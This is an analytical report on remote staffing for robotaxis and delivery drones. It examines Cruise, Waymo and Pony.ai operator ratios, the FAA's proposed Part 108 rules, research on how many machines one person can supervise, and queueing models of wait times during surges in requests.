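The most heated dispute over Part 108 is about right of way. Drones would have to yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. In its comment, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association opposed giving drones any blanket priority over aircraft that don't broadcast (AOPA, 2025).

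Aircraft detection affects staffing because a coordinator can respond only to what the system displays. If the display relies on broadcasts, a crop-spraying plane without a transmitter won't appear on it, whether the coordinator is overseeing two drones or 50. According to Pilot Institute, the proposal would require drones to detect such aircraft automatically only in the most crowded areas. Elsewhere, avoiding a collision could depend on the plane's pilot spotting a small drone.

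Hiring more coordinators would not solve this problem. A company could install ground radar, as UPS Flight Forward did, or post observers. The business aviation group NBAA (2025) suggested that the existing right-of-way rules would need only minor changes if all aircraft had to broadcast their position and drones could detect and avoid them.

The FAA reopened comments on right of way and electronic broadcasting in January 2026, but not on staffing. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. If the final rule required drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, coordinators would have more traffic to follow unless the drones also avoided those aircraft on their own. Manufacturers would then have to retest their ratios with the additional aircraft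 on the screen.

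## What Cruise, Waymo and other companies have disclosed about staffing

Under the proposed Part 108, drone companies would have to record the names of the staff they assign to each flight. Robotaxi companies publish no such records. Most of what the public knows about their staffing comes from statements that Cruise made in November 2023 and Waymo made in February 2026, when each was under pressure from the press or Congress. The companies counted different people and different cars, and Waymo's ratio looks much closer to Cruise's once both are calculated the same way.

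### Cruise's 1.5 workers per car

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, grounded its driverless cars after a crash that injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. About a month later, the New York Times reported, in a passage quoted by DSHR's Blog (2023), that Cruise had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, and a "vast operations staff" of 1.5 workers per vehicle. Two people familiar with the operation told the newspaper that workers stepped in every 2.5 to five miles.

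Readers could easily infer from those two figures that there was more than one remote operator for every car. Marcus, in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, read the staffing figure as "1.5 external operators for every vehicle". He wrote that, if that was right, the cars were far less capable than Cruise had led the public to believe.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the web forum Hacker News that remote assistants helped the cars 2–4% of the time on average. He said the newspaper's mileage figure was how often a car opened a session with an assistant, and that the car resolved many of those sessions before anyone looked. He believed the 1.5 workers included people who clean, charge and maintain the cars. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* includes his post and a long extract from CNBC's report on it.

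Cruise then told CNBC that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, that a car opened a session every four to five miles, and that assistants answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds.

Cruise and The New York Times disagreed less about how often remote workers were involved than about what those workers did. The Times wrote that they frequently had to "do something to remotely control a car". A Cruise spokesperson, quoted in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, said that assistants gave the car information about where to go and did not control it.

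### How busy Cruise's assistants were

Cruise's figures are consistent with each other if its cars averaged about 10 miles per hour, including stops. A car would take 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles. If it was in a session for 2–4% of that time, the average session lasted about 30 to 70 seconds. This fits Vogt's statement that many sessions took seconds and some took much longer. For example, nine ten-second confirmations and one six-minute detour average 45 seconds.

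The three-second figure measures how long the car waited for an answer, not how long the help lasted. Some Slashdot readers thought it meant that an assistant solved the problem in three seconds, and they doubted that anyone could.

Multiplying the number of cars per assistant by the share of time each car needs help gives the assistants' utilisation, the share of their on-duty time that they spend on requests. An assistant with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is busy for 30% of the shift, with a 36-second request every two minutes. With 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time, the assistant is busy for 80% of the shift, with a 58-second request every 72 seconds.

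Cruise's assistants were probably busy well under 80% of the time. In a pool of 20 assistants who are busy 80% of the time, with requests arriving at random, standard queueing formulas give a wait of more than three seconds for about one request in five, far worse than Cruise reported. At 60%, fewer than one in 50 would wait that long. Vogt also wrote that the company was "intentionally over staffed" to handle local bursts of requests, and that he expected to need fewer assistants per car as the fleet grew.

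Session time may also overstate the assistants' work, because it could include sessions that nobody looked at. Cruise did not define "answered". If assistants began work on 98% of sessions within three seconds, the "many" sessions that cars resolved by themselves must have ended almost at once. But "answered" may have meant only that the software had connected the car to an assistant's screen.

### What the other workers did

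The control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, ran 24 hours a day with hourly staff, according to Fortune (2024). Staffing one seat around the clock takes about 4.2 employees, so with one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, Cruise needed 0.2 to 0.3 assistants on its payroll per car, or somewhat more after allowing for leave. That leaves about 1.2 of the 1.5 workers per car for other jobs, which supports Vogt's explanation. If the newspaper's figure covered all 400 cars, Cruise had about 600 operations workers, including roughly 80 to 110 assistants.

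Confusing one group with the other greatly changes cost estimates. DSHR's Blog calculated that a robotaxi with no staff would be about $54 a day cheaper than an Uber and its driver. It then added 1.5 workers at $18 an hour, which made the robotaxi $162 a day more expensive. The added labor costs $216 a day, equivalent to 12 hours of work per car. Remote assistance at Cruise's stated ratio takes 72 to 96 minutes per car per day, which costs $22 to $29 at the same wage. If assistants had been its only staff, the robotaxi would still have been cheaper than the Uber.

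Most of the labour cost was therefore in depots and on the roadside. This helps explain Vogt's remark that there was little to gain from reducing the 2–4% much further. At that wage, halving the number of assistants would have saved Cruise less than $15 per car per day.

### Waymo's 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles

On 17 February 2026, Waymo announced that it had roughly 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles, a ratio of about one to 43. The fleet was driving over four million miles a week. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* noted that the company had previously kept such numbers confidential, and treated the number of agents as a clue to how often cars need help.

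Futurism wrote that Waymo's ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 vehicles supported the company's claim that its software does nearly all the driving. A post on Human Progress argued that so few agents could cover the fleet only because the cars handle most situations "without requesting human input".

Waymo's mileage can be used to test that argument. Seventy people on duty for all 168 hours of a week provide 11,760 agent-hours. Four million miles divided by 11,760 is about 340 miles per agent-hour. If each request took 30 seconds, an agent who was never idle could answer 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The table shows the number of miles driven per answered request under other assumptions.

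| Average time per request | Agents busy 100% of the time | Busy 50% | Busy 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 5.7 | 28 |
| 60 seconds | 5.7 | 11 | 57 |

Waymo has published neither of the two quantities needed to identify the right cell in the table. It says that an answer arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average, which favours the upper rows. Agents need some idle time to answer that quickly, so the first column is a limit rather than an estimate. Cruise's rate of one session every four to five miles would still fit between the first two columns. The ratio of one to 43 is compatible with help anywhere from every few miles to every 50 miles.

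The cars may also send far more requests than agents answer, since Waymo says that the vast majority resolve themselves before an agent responds. If nine out of ten requests did so without taking any agent time, one answer every 2.8 miles would mean one request about every 500 yards.

Human Progress is right that these can't be "just remote-controlled cars". Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour across the fleet. That takes about 2,400 cars on the road at once at an average of 10 miles per hour, or about 1,200 at 20 miles per hour. Each agent then covers between 17 and 34 operating cars, so a car can have an agent's attention for at most 3–6% of its time on the road. But a car could still need help on every trip even if it drove itself 97% of the time.

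On this basis, Waymo's ratio of one agent to 17–34 cars overlaps with Cruise's one to 15–20. Much of the apparent gap between 43 and 20 comes from counting Waymo's parked cars. Waymo's cars may still need much less help than Cruise's did. Waymo says software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, and its agents may spend most of a shift waiting. But its staffing figures can't establish this, because they would be the same if the cars needed about as much help as Cruise's did and the agents were busier.

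The calculation also averages over the whole week. It counts all 70 people as available for ordinary requests, although the total includes the Event Response Team. If ten of the 70 were on that team, each of the other 60 would cover about 400 miles of fleet driving per hour.

### Newer figures for Waymo's fleet

Waymo has grown quickly since February. By August it had nearly 4,000 cars and about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to The Star. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a city-by-city count that adds up to at least 3,800 cars.

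Waymo does not seem to have published a newer number of agents. There is no reason to think that staffing stayed the same between February and August, so dividing August's fleet by February's staff, which gives one agent to 57 vehicles, is not a reliable estimate. To keep the February ratio, Waymo would need about 93 agents on duty, which would mean about 100 more on the payroll. The actual number on duty could be above or below 93, because Waymo told Senator Markey that staffing would follow the request rate, which it expected to keep falling.

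The fleet-wide ratio also hides differences between cities. Herger's list puts more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, a little over half of the total. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September, roughly 70% of the national figure for August. Californian cars are busier than the rest, so they probably send more requests per car. A state that divided the pool of agents among cities by number of cars would underestimate California's share of the agents' work.

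Hubbard adds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Requests on those miles take up agents' time too, so a company that reported only requests made during rides could leave out those from almost half of its driving. In February Waymo's fleet drove about ten miles for each paid trip. At one answered request every 2.8 miles, agents would answer three or four requests per trip, some before the rider got in.

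### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Waymo's figures appeared in its reply to an investigation by Senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions to each of Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how many remote sessions they had per mile or per trip, in what share of sessions the human's input changed the vehicle's plan, and how many operators they had at each centre.

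None of the seven companies disclosed how often their vehicles get help, even after follow-up inquiries from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Only Waymo said how many people it has on duty. May Mobility wrote that it employs "a relatively small number" of agents. Aurora named its two centres but not the number of specialists in them. When asked how often its vehicles get help, Aurora replied that it "varies", and Tesla did not address the question in its letter.

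Waymo disclosed its 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles in the same letter in which it classed "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential business information. Those figures already give an overall ratio, but Markey had requested internal policies, so Waymo was probably protecting the ratios it uses for planning. Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day, and a target for Phoenix at 3 a.m. would reveal much more than a worldwide total does.

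The companies gave several reasons for secrecy. Waymo argued that disclosing request rates would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress, growth plans and customer service. May Mobility made a similar argument and added that companies measure these things differently, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Tesla cited trade secrets. Nuro said that disclosing details could also create security vulnerabilities or compromise privacy.

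Waymo's commercial argument has some merit. A rival who knew how often Waymo's cars need an answer, and how long each answer takes, could estimate Waymo's labour costs and the quality of its software. But the rival couldn't learn from those figures how to build such a car. Companies can release such figures, since Cruise published its session rate, assisted time and operator ratio within days when its reputation was at stake.

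May Mobility's point about comparability is stronger, as the confusion over Cruise's 1.5 workers shows, but it justifies common definitions rather than publishing nothing. Waymo's objection to raw request counts is weaker, because Markey also asked for the share of sessions in which a human changed the plan, and Waymo withheld that too.

Regulators might still get the data in private. Waymo objected to putting it in a letter that might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections". Aurora offered a further briefing, and Tesla offered to discuss other channels. Several companies had already briefed Markey's staff, so the staff may know more than their report contains.

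Level 4 autonomy depends on whether a vehicle can always stop safely without help, however often it requests advice. A car that calls every three miles can therefore qualify, so frequent requests wouldn't necessarily undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, although Markey's office argues that they would. Outsiders still need to know the frequency to work out how busy a company's assistants are.

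### Zoox, Tesla, Baidu and Pony.ai

Zoox has not disclosed a ratio or headcount. It uses utilisation figures to decide how many robotaxis to run, but hasn't published its target or average. These figures would be more informative than a ratio because they reflect how often cars call for help and how long each call takes.

Tesla has centres in Austin and Palo Alto but gives no staff numbers for either. The Palo Alto operators also provide backup for the Austin service, so a count of staff by city would not show which cars they cover. Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* reports that Tesla told California's utilities regulator, in a filing of 13 February 2026, that its service there uses both in-car drivers and remote operators. A ratio that combined the two states would be meaningless, because each Californian car has at least one person in it in addition to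 the remote staff.

Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis in China, has no confirmed remote operator ratio. Smith's *Comparing Robotaxis* describes the work of Baidu's Wuhan staff as remote driving with vehicle-like controls, based on public information and his rides in early 2025. Any figure Baidu released would therefore count people whose sessions probably last longer than those of Waymo's agents.

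Pony.ai, another Chinese company, is the only one of the four with a public ratio, which is a target. In Pony AI's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou said that the ratio of remote assistants to vehicles was "on track to reach 1:30 by year-end". The company had just over 900 vehicles at the time, so a 1:30 ratio would mean about 30 assistants. Lou did not specify whether the ratio counted assistants on duty or on the payroll. If it counted the payroll, only about seven would be on duty at a time, or one for roughly every 126 vehicles.

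Pony.ai has not clearly confirmed that it met its target of one remote assistant per 30 vehicles. Its fleet had passed 1,700 vehicles by 24 May 2026, according to KrASIA, and it aims for more than 3,000 by the end of the year. At the target ratio, it would need about 57 assistants for 1,700 vehicles and 100 for 3,000.

The target is also ten times the limit of three vehicles per remote safety officer in China's national guidelines. Human Progress states that the Chinese requirement has since loosened. Pony.ai might also distinguish its remote assistants from the safety officers in the guidelines, and could then meet both the target and the limit with two groups of staff.

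| Company and date | Figure | People counted | Vehicles counted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 1.5 workers per vehicle | All operations staff, including cleaners and mechanics | Fleet of 400 | Press report; Cruise disputed how people read it |
| Cruise, November 2023 | One to 15–20 | Remote assistants, apparently on duty | Driverless cars on the road | Company's account of past practice |
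| Waymo, February 2026 | One to 43 | Agents on duty, including the Event Response Team | Whole fleet | Calculated from two company totals |
| Pony.ai, November 2025 | One to 30 | Remote assistants; on duty or employed not stated | Not stated | Target for the end of 2025 |
| Zoox, March 2026 | None | – | – | Monitors utilisation but does not publish it |
| Tesla, March 2026 | None | – | – | Withheld details as trade secrets |
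| Baidu | None confirmed | – | – | – |

Pony.ai presents its ratio to investors as a measure of progress. Its executive Wang Haojun, quoted by Longport, said that companies such as Waymo no longer emphasise miles per intervention, and that fleet size and the remote assistance ratio are the measures that matter for a driverless service. The ratio is a good guide to labour costs, but as a measure of the technology it is easier to manipulate than miles per intervention, because a company can raise it immediately by putting fewer assistants on duty.

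The savings also shrink quickly as the ratio rises. In a service that runs around the clock, one assistant to three cars means eight hours of assistant time per car per day. Pony.ai's newest cars in Guangzhou each earned RMB 299 a day after discounts, so at that ratio a wage of about RMB 37 an hour would have used up all of that revenue. At one to 30, each car needs 48 minutes of assistant time a day, and at one to 60 it needs 24. A company therefore has a strong commercial reason to exceed three cars per assistant, but only a weak one to go from 30 to 60.

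## How many machines one person can attend to

Pony.ai's target of 30 robotaxis per assistant and China's limit of three per safety officer could both be reasonable. The number of machines one person can handle depends on how long each machine runs well on its own and how long the person spends on it each time it needs help.

### The fan-out model

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. They calculate it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, how long a person must spend to bring it back up. Measured in time, the relationship is:

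$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect tolerance} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Suppose a robotaxi drives for 29 and a half minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. Each 1,800-second cycle takes 30 seconds of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 60. A perfectly organised operator would finish with the sixtieth car just as the first needed help again. If the operator instead had to steer each car for three minutes in every half-hour, the fan-out would be ten.

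Neglect tolerance depends on the operator as well as the machine. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer, even though it gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also found that people who don't trust a robot step in sooner. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore use "activity time", which they measure along with fan-out itself.

Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots become. Software can choose the next robot, but the person still has to work out what is wrong with it, which may take longer if they don't know why the software chose it. Waymo's agents have to do this whenever a request comes from an unfamiliar street. If understanding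 the scene added 15 seconds to each 30-second request, the robotaxi's fan-out would fall from 60 to about 40.

### Waiting for an operator who hasn't noticed

The basic formula assumes that the operator is always ready for the next machine. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time machines spend waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

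$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect tolerance}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

An average wait of one minute would cut the robotaxi's fan-out from 60 to about 21.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays by asking 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, to supervise four simulated military drones. Each person worked two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. The software's help ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

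Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone's problem once they had selected it. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits for an operator to notice the problem averaged 264 seconds. Failure to notice caused 63% of all delay in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, with the smallest drop in the most automated version.

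One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed drones needing immediate help.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The experiment is better evidence about monitors than about assistants. When a robotaxi sends a request and software assigns it to an available assistant, nobody has to notice the problem first, which removes the largest delay that Cummings and Mitchell measured. Their formula counts a second of waiting as heavily as a second of work, though an operator can help one machine while another waits. Equal weighting makes sense for a drone flying towards enemy defences, but it understates how many cars an assistant can serve if the cars wait in parking bays.

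### Watching many machines

Monitoring depends on vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events during a long, mostly uneventful watch. Vigilance tends to decline over time. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, cite earlier research in which people supervising several drones did worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. They caution that the 40–70% range may not apply to every kind of operation.

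*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to commercial drone delivery. Oregon State University and Wing had six Wing pilots use the company's own interface to supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each pilot spent an hour with about 30 drones in the air and another hour with an average of 76. The researchers used the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with overload starting at 60. Workload averaged about 29 with either number of drones. A computer model that the team had adapted for delivery drones had predicted 78 for the smaller number and 92 for the larger.

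Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. That is too strong for a study of six people. Every pilot also did the busier session second, so familiarity with the task could have hidden some effect of the extra drones. Wing helped design the study and would benefit from a higher ratio.

Still, the result makes sense because the pilots' main decision was whether to pause the whole service, and that depended on the weather and on nearby crewed aircraft. About 72% of their interactions were with the display of crewed traffic, which is much the same whether a company has 30 drones in the air or 76. The finding probably holds for that job, but it wouldn't hold for a pilot who had to choose a landing place for each drone.

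The pilots' response to bad weather is more worrying. Near the end of each session, the researchers changed the weather report to show conditions in which the pilot should have stopped deliveries. A few pilots still hadn't stopped them several minutes later, probably because they hadn't noticed the change, although most knew roughly when to expect an update. Only 3% of the pilots' glances during the whole study went to the weather report. Workload was normal throughout, so a comfortable workload doesn't guarantee that a person monitoring drones will notice important changes.

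A person monitoring road vehicles has more to look at, because each vehicle has its own street scene. That may be why people in Bogg and Birrell's study, which influenced California's bill, did best when watching five to seven vehicles, far fewer than Wing's 76. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five incidents. The participants wanted a view all around the truck, and they couldn't tell when it was able to drive itself again.

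*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared alerts for people watching ground vehicles and drones for hazards. Alerts that people could feel, with or without a visual signal, improved their awareness compared with visual alerts alone and didn't increase their workload. But the researchers measured both with questionnaires, and people who miss a hazard may not realise it.

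Monitors also stop watching the other vehicles when they step in to help one. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a control room where a fleet manager watches many vehicles and passes problems to a remote operator, who handles one at a time. A fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes its remote operator. If that person was monitoring ten cars and has no colleague to step in, nobody is watching the other nine.

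### Answering several requests

Assistants have to switch between unfamiliar scenes, though they don't need to watch for trouble. Colley and colleagues tested this switching with 23 people aged 18 to 28 who had no experience of remote work. One to four simulated cars requested help at the same moment, and each participant had two minutes to guide them all through motorway roadworks. Participants tried three methods: choosing a path that the software suggested, placing points for the car to follow, and drawing the path with a mouse.

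On a 20-point scale, participants rated their task load at 5.5 with one car and 9.5 with four. With more cars, they missed more requests and left cars standing for longer. The method of guiding the cars mattered about as much as the number of cars. Average task load was 6.1 when participants chose a suggested path and 9.7 when they drew one, and the difference in missed requests between the two methods was largest with four cars. A company whose cars propose a plan for approval, as Motional's do, can therefore probably assign more cars to each assistant than one whose staff draw every path.

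Colley's experiment tested four simultaneous requests. A fleet of 50 cars that rarely need help might seldom produce that many at once, so the experiment doesn't support a cap of four cars per assistant.

NASA researchers Saephan and Sadler measured a more repetitive kind of request, radio calls to air traffic controllers. In the simulation they used, 12 licensed pilots made these calls on behalf of four or 12 air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. Saephan and Sadler analysed 1,075 calls, which averaged about 14 seconds. They then generated 1,000 half-hour periods of traffic by computer for each number of aircraft from four to 12, and calculated the waits with a standard queueing model.

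| Aircraft per pilot | Share of time the pilot is busy | Chance of no wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 72% | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 45% | 17 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 20% | 56 seconds |

When the number of aircraft tripled, waits became almost ten times as long. Pilots in the original simulation rated their workload near the top of the scale when they had 12 aircraft. In Saephan and Sadler's model, pilot utilisation stays between 40% and 70% with six to ten aircraft, but the model covers only radio calls and assumes that pilots switch between them instantly. A pilot who also had other duties and needed time to switch between calls would probably reach 70% with fewer aircraft.

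### Crews that share aircraft

NASA uses the term "m:N" for a crew of m people who jointly run N aircraft. Its working group on the subject suspects that workload depends more on how many problems need a person than on the number of aircraft. Samantha Emerson of Aptima, a NASA contractor, makes a similar argument in DRONELIFE. In Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*, Emerson adds that the limit depends on nearby air traffic and the size of the area each person covers.

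Sharing aircraft among pilots is harder than sharing robotaxi requests among remote assistants. An assistant's involvement with a car usually ends once the assistant has answered its request, but someone must remain responsible for an aircraft throughout its flight. A pilot who hands one over must therefore pass on its route, condition and any unresolved problem. According to Aptima, mechanical failures or crowded airspace may force such handovers when the crew is already busy. A second pilot saves little time if explaining a problem takes as long as solving it.

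NASA and university researchers have studied several parts of this problem:

- In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, researchers tested whether automation could help a team manage its workload during simulated deliveries.
- For *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, ten drone experts reported how they would prefer to divide the work. The researchers looked at the effects of workload, trust and self-confidence.
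- The simulation in *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) dealt with the extra work of coordinating aircraft between several people.
- *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* describes a NASA interface for operators responsible for 100 small drones. It has a map in the centre, with lists of aircraft and alerts at the sides.

The FAA has also funded research through ASSURE, an alliance that modelled one pilot flying several drones (ASSURE, 2021). In a separate review of about 100 papers, ASSURE found that most earlier studies were "human-in-the-loop", meaning that people operated a real or simulated system.

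### How simulations differ from a working shift

Most of the evidence for high ratios comes from simulators. Aerospace America reports that when researchers at NASA's Langley centre flew five real drones at once, each supervisor watched only one. The researchers used simulations to study supervisors with several aircraft.

Experiments are also short. Wing's pilots worked for an hour at a time and Cummings's volunteers for half an hour, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. A decline in vigilance late in a shift wouldn't appear in either experiment.

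Events are much more frequent in the laboratory than in real operations. Cummings and Mitchell's participants had to change their plans at least seven times in half an hour, so they knew something would happen soon. Someone monitoring a reliable fleet might go weeks without seeing a serious hazard. Experiments therefore probably overestimate both how busy monitors are and how reliably they notice rare events.

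Other differences make the laboratory harder than the job. Colley's participants had about 80 minutes for the whole experiment, including training and questionnaires, while professional assistants handle similar requests every day and should become faster. But the laboratory was also easier in some ways, because Colley left out communication delays and nobody could get hurt. With differences in both directions, there is no simple way to convert a laboratory result into a legal ratio.

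### One agent with 50 cars and 20 agents with 1,000

Fan-out is the number of machines that would take up all of one person's time. It doesn't measure how long machines wait for attention when an operator has fewer than that. That wait depends on chance and on how many people share the work.

In the same example, each robotaxi sends two requests an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. An agent with 50 cars receives 100 requests an hour, which take 50 minutes to handle, so the agent's utilisation is 83%. A pool of 20 agents with 1,000 cars has the same ratio and utilisation.

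Requests don't arrive at even intervals, however. The usual model assumes that they arrive at random and independently, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, then gives the probability that a request finds every agent busy. For *c* agents, and an average of *a* requests in progress, it is:

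$$C = \frac{\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}$$

The value of *a* is the number of requests per second multiplied by the average handling time, *s*. The average wait is *C* × *s* / (*c* − *a*).

For the lone agent, *a* and *C* are both 0.833, so the average wait is 150 seconds. For the pool, *a* is 16.7 and *C* is 0.34, so the average wait is about three seconds. The table includes other combinations with the same request rate and handling time.

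| Agents | Cars | Cars per agent | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8% | 8% | 2.7 seconds |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 83% | 83% | 150 seconds |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 83% | 76% | 68 seconds |
| 5 | 250 | 50 | 83% | 62% | 22 seconds |
| 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 83% | 34% | 3 seconds |
| 20 | 840 | 42 | 70% | 9% | 0.5 seconds |

Pooling works because a car can go to any free agent. If 20 agents each had their own 50 cars, a car whose agent was busy would have to wait even while other agents sat idle. In a pool, it waits only if all 20 are busy. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses the same idea for remote supervisors, replacing many separate queues with one.

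A large pool can still be overloaded. If agents needed five more seconds to understand each scene, utilisation would rise from 83% to 97%. The average wait would grow from three seconds to 54 seconds in the pool, and from two and a half minutes to about 20 minutes for the lone agent. At 36 seconds per request, requests would take up all of the agents' time in both cases, and the queues would keep growing.

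The waits depend on the model's assumptions. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the lone agent's cars would wait 75 seconds on average. If nine in ten took about seven seconds and the tenth took four minutes, the average handling time would still be 30 seconds, but the average wait would be about eight minutes. Under the formula, waiting cars can also send new requests. If they couldn't, the lone agent's average wait would fall to about 84 seconds, while the pool's would still be two or three seconds. The assumption that requests are independent fails when a power cut stops many cars at once.

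### What pooling means for each view

A lone agent could match the pool's three-second wait only with at most five or six cars. At this request rate, California's proposed cap of five would suit a company with one agent on duty but be about ten times too strict for a pool of 20 agents. The cap also wouldn't guarantee short waits if the cars needed help more often.

Estimates of fan-out depend heavily on the assumed request rate. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that each vehicle would need five minutes of help once every 397 hours, which gives a fan-out of almost 4,800. That rate came from how often Waymo's system disengaged while driving in California in 2018, not from requests for remote advice, so it is probably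 far too low for a current robotaxi service. By comparison, Cruise's cars opened a session every four to five miles.

At the same ratio, different tasks can take up very different amounts of an operator's time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator shared by ten robots would be busy 8.5% of the time if the robots were learning one handling task and 30.8% if they were learning another. According to the paper, these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once.

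A cap on machines per person is easier to justify for monitors, because pooling doesn't give them more attention per machine. Two people who watch 20 cars together have no more time for each car than two who watch ten each. But the same cap wouldn't suit both Wing's pilots, who mostly watch for weather and crewed aircraft, and someone looking for hazards on ten different streets.

A larger robotaxi fleet can need fewer assistants per car, as the companies say. But the short average response time they usually cite as evidence doesn't show that the assistants' workload is manageable. The pool of 20 assistants responds in three seconds on average, but they are busy 83% of the time, well above the 70% at which earlier studies found that performance suffers. To bring that down to 70%, the company would have to take 160 cars off the road or hire more assistants.

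The companies' argument also requires that a car can safely wait for help. The model in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* is better for vehicles that can't, because in it a request fails if every supervisor is busy. With 1,000 vehicles and the same workload, 20 supervisors would miss about 8% of requests. Getting that below 1% would take 26 supervisors, and getting it below 0.1% would take 30.

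A regulator that approves the whole system can check request rates, handling times and pool size together, which is an advantage over setting a fixed ratio. But a fleet cap also limits the size of the pool. Under the FAA's proposed permit for up to 100 delivery drones, a company with one flight coordinator per 50 drones would have at most two on duty. With the workload in the table, a drone would wait an average of 68 seconds for help, compared with three seconds in a fleet ten times as large. If a manufacturer tested a ratio of one to 50 with 20 coordinators and put it in the manual, a customer with two coordinators could follow the manual and still leave drones waiting more than a minute on average.

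## When many machines need help at once

The three-second wait in a pool of 20 agents depends on requests arriving independently. On an ordinary day they mostly do, because a badly parked van in Phoenix is unrelated to a burst pipe in Los Angeles. But a power cut, a network failure, a flood, a street festival or a faulty software update can leave hundreds of vehicles needing help within minutes. A company that staffs for its average hour, plus a small margin for random variation, will then have far too few agents.

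### How a backlog grows

In the fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each of the 20 agents can clear 120 requests an hour, so together they can clear 2,400, compared with a normal demand of 2,000. If a power cut triples demand to 6,000, the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour. A request sent at the end of the first hour has an hour and a half of work ahead of it. Even if the power came back at that moment, the agents would need nine hours to catch up, because they could clear only 400 more requests an hour than they received.

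This calculation overstates the problem in one way, because the fleet has only 1,000 cars and a waiting car may not send a second request. Real vehicles may also cancel requests, as Waymo's do when they resolve a question themselves, or repeat requests that nobody has answered. If each car waits for its answer and then drives for an average of ten minutes before it needs help again, the number of stopped cars reaches about 570 after half an hour and levels off at about 600. Once the power returns, the agents need about 40 minutes to catch up.

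Requests probably also take longer to answer in a crisis. If each took 45 seconds instead of 30, the operators would answer 1,600 an hour, and more than 700 cars would stand still.

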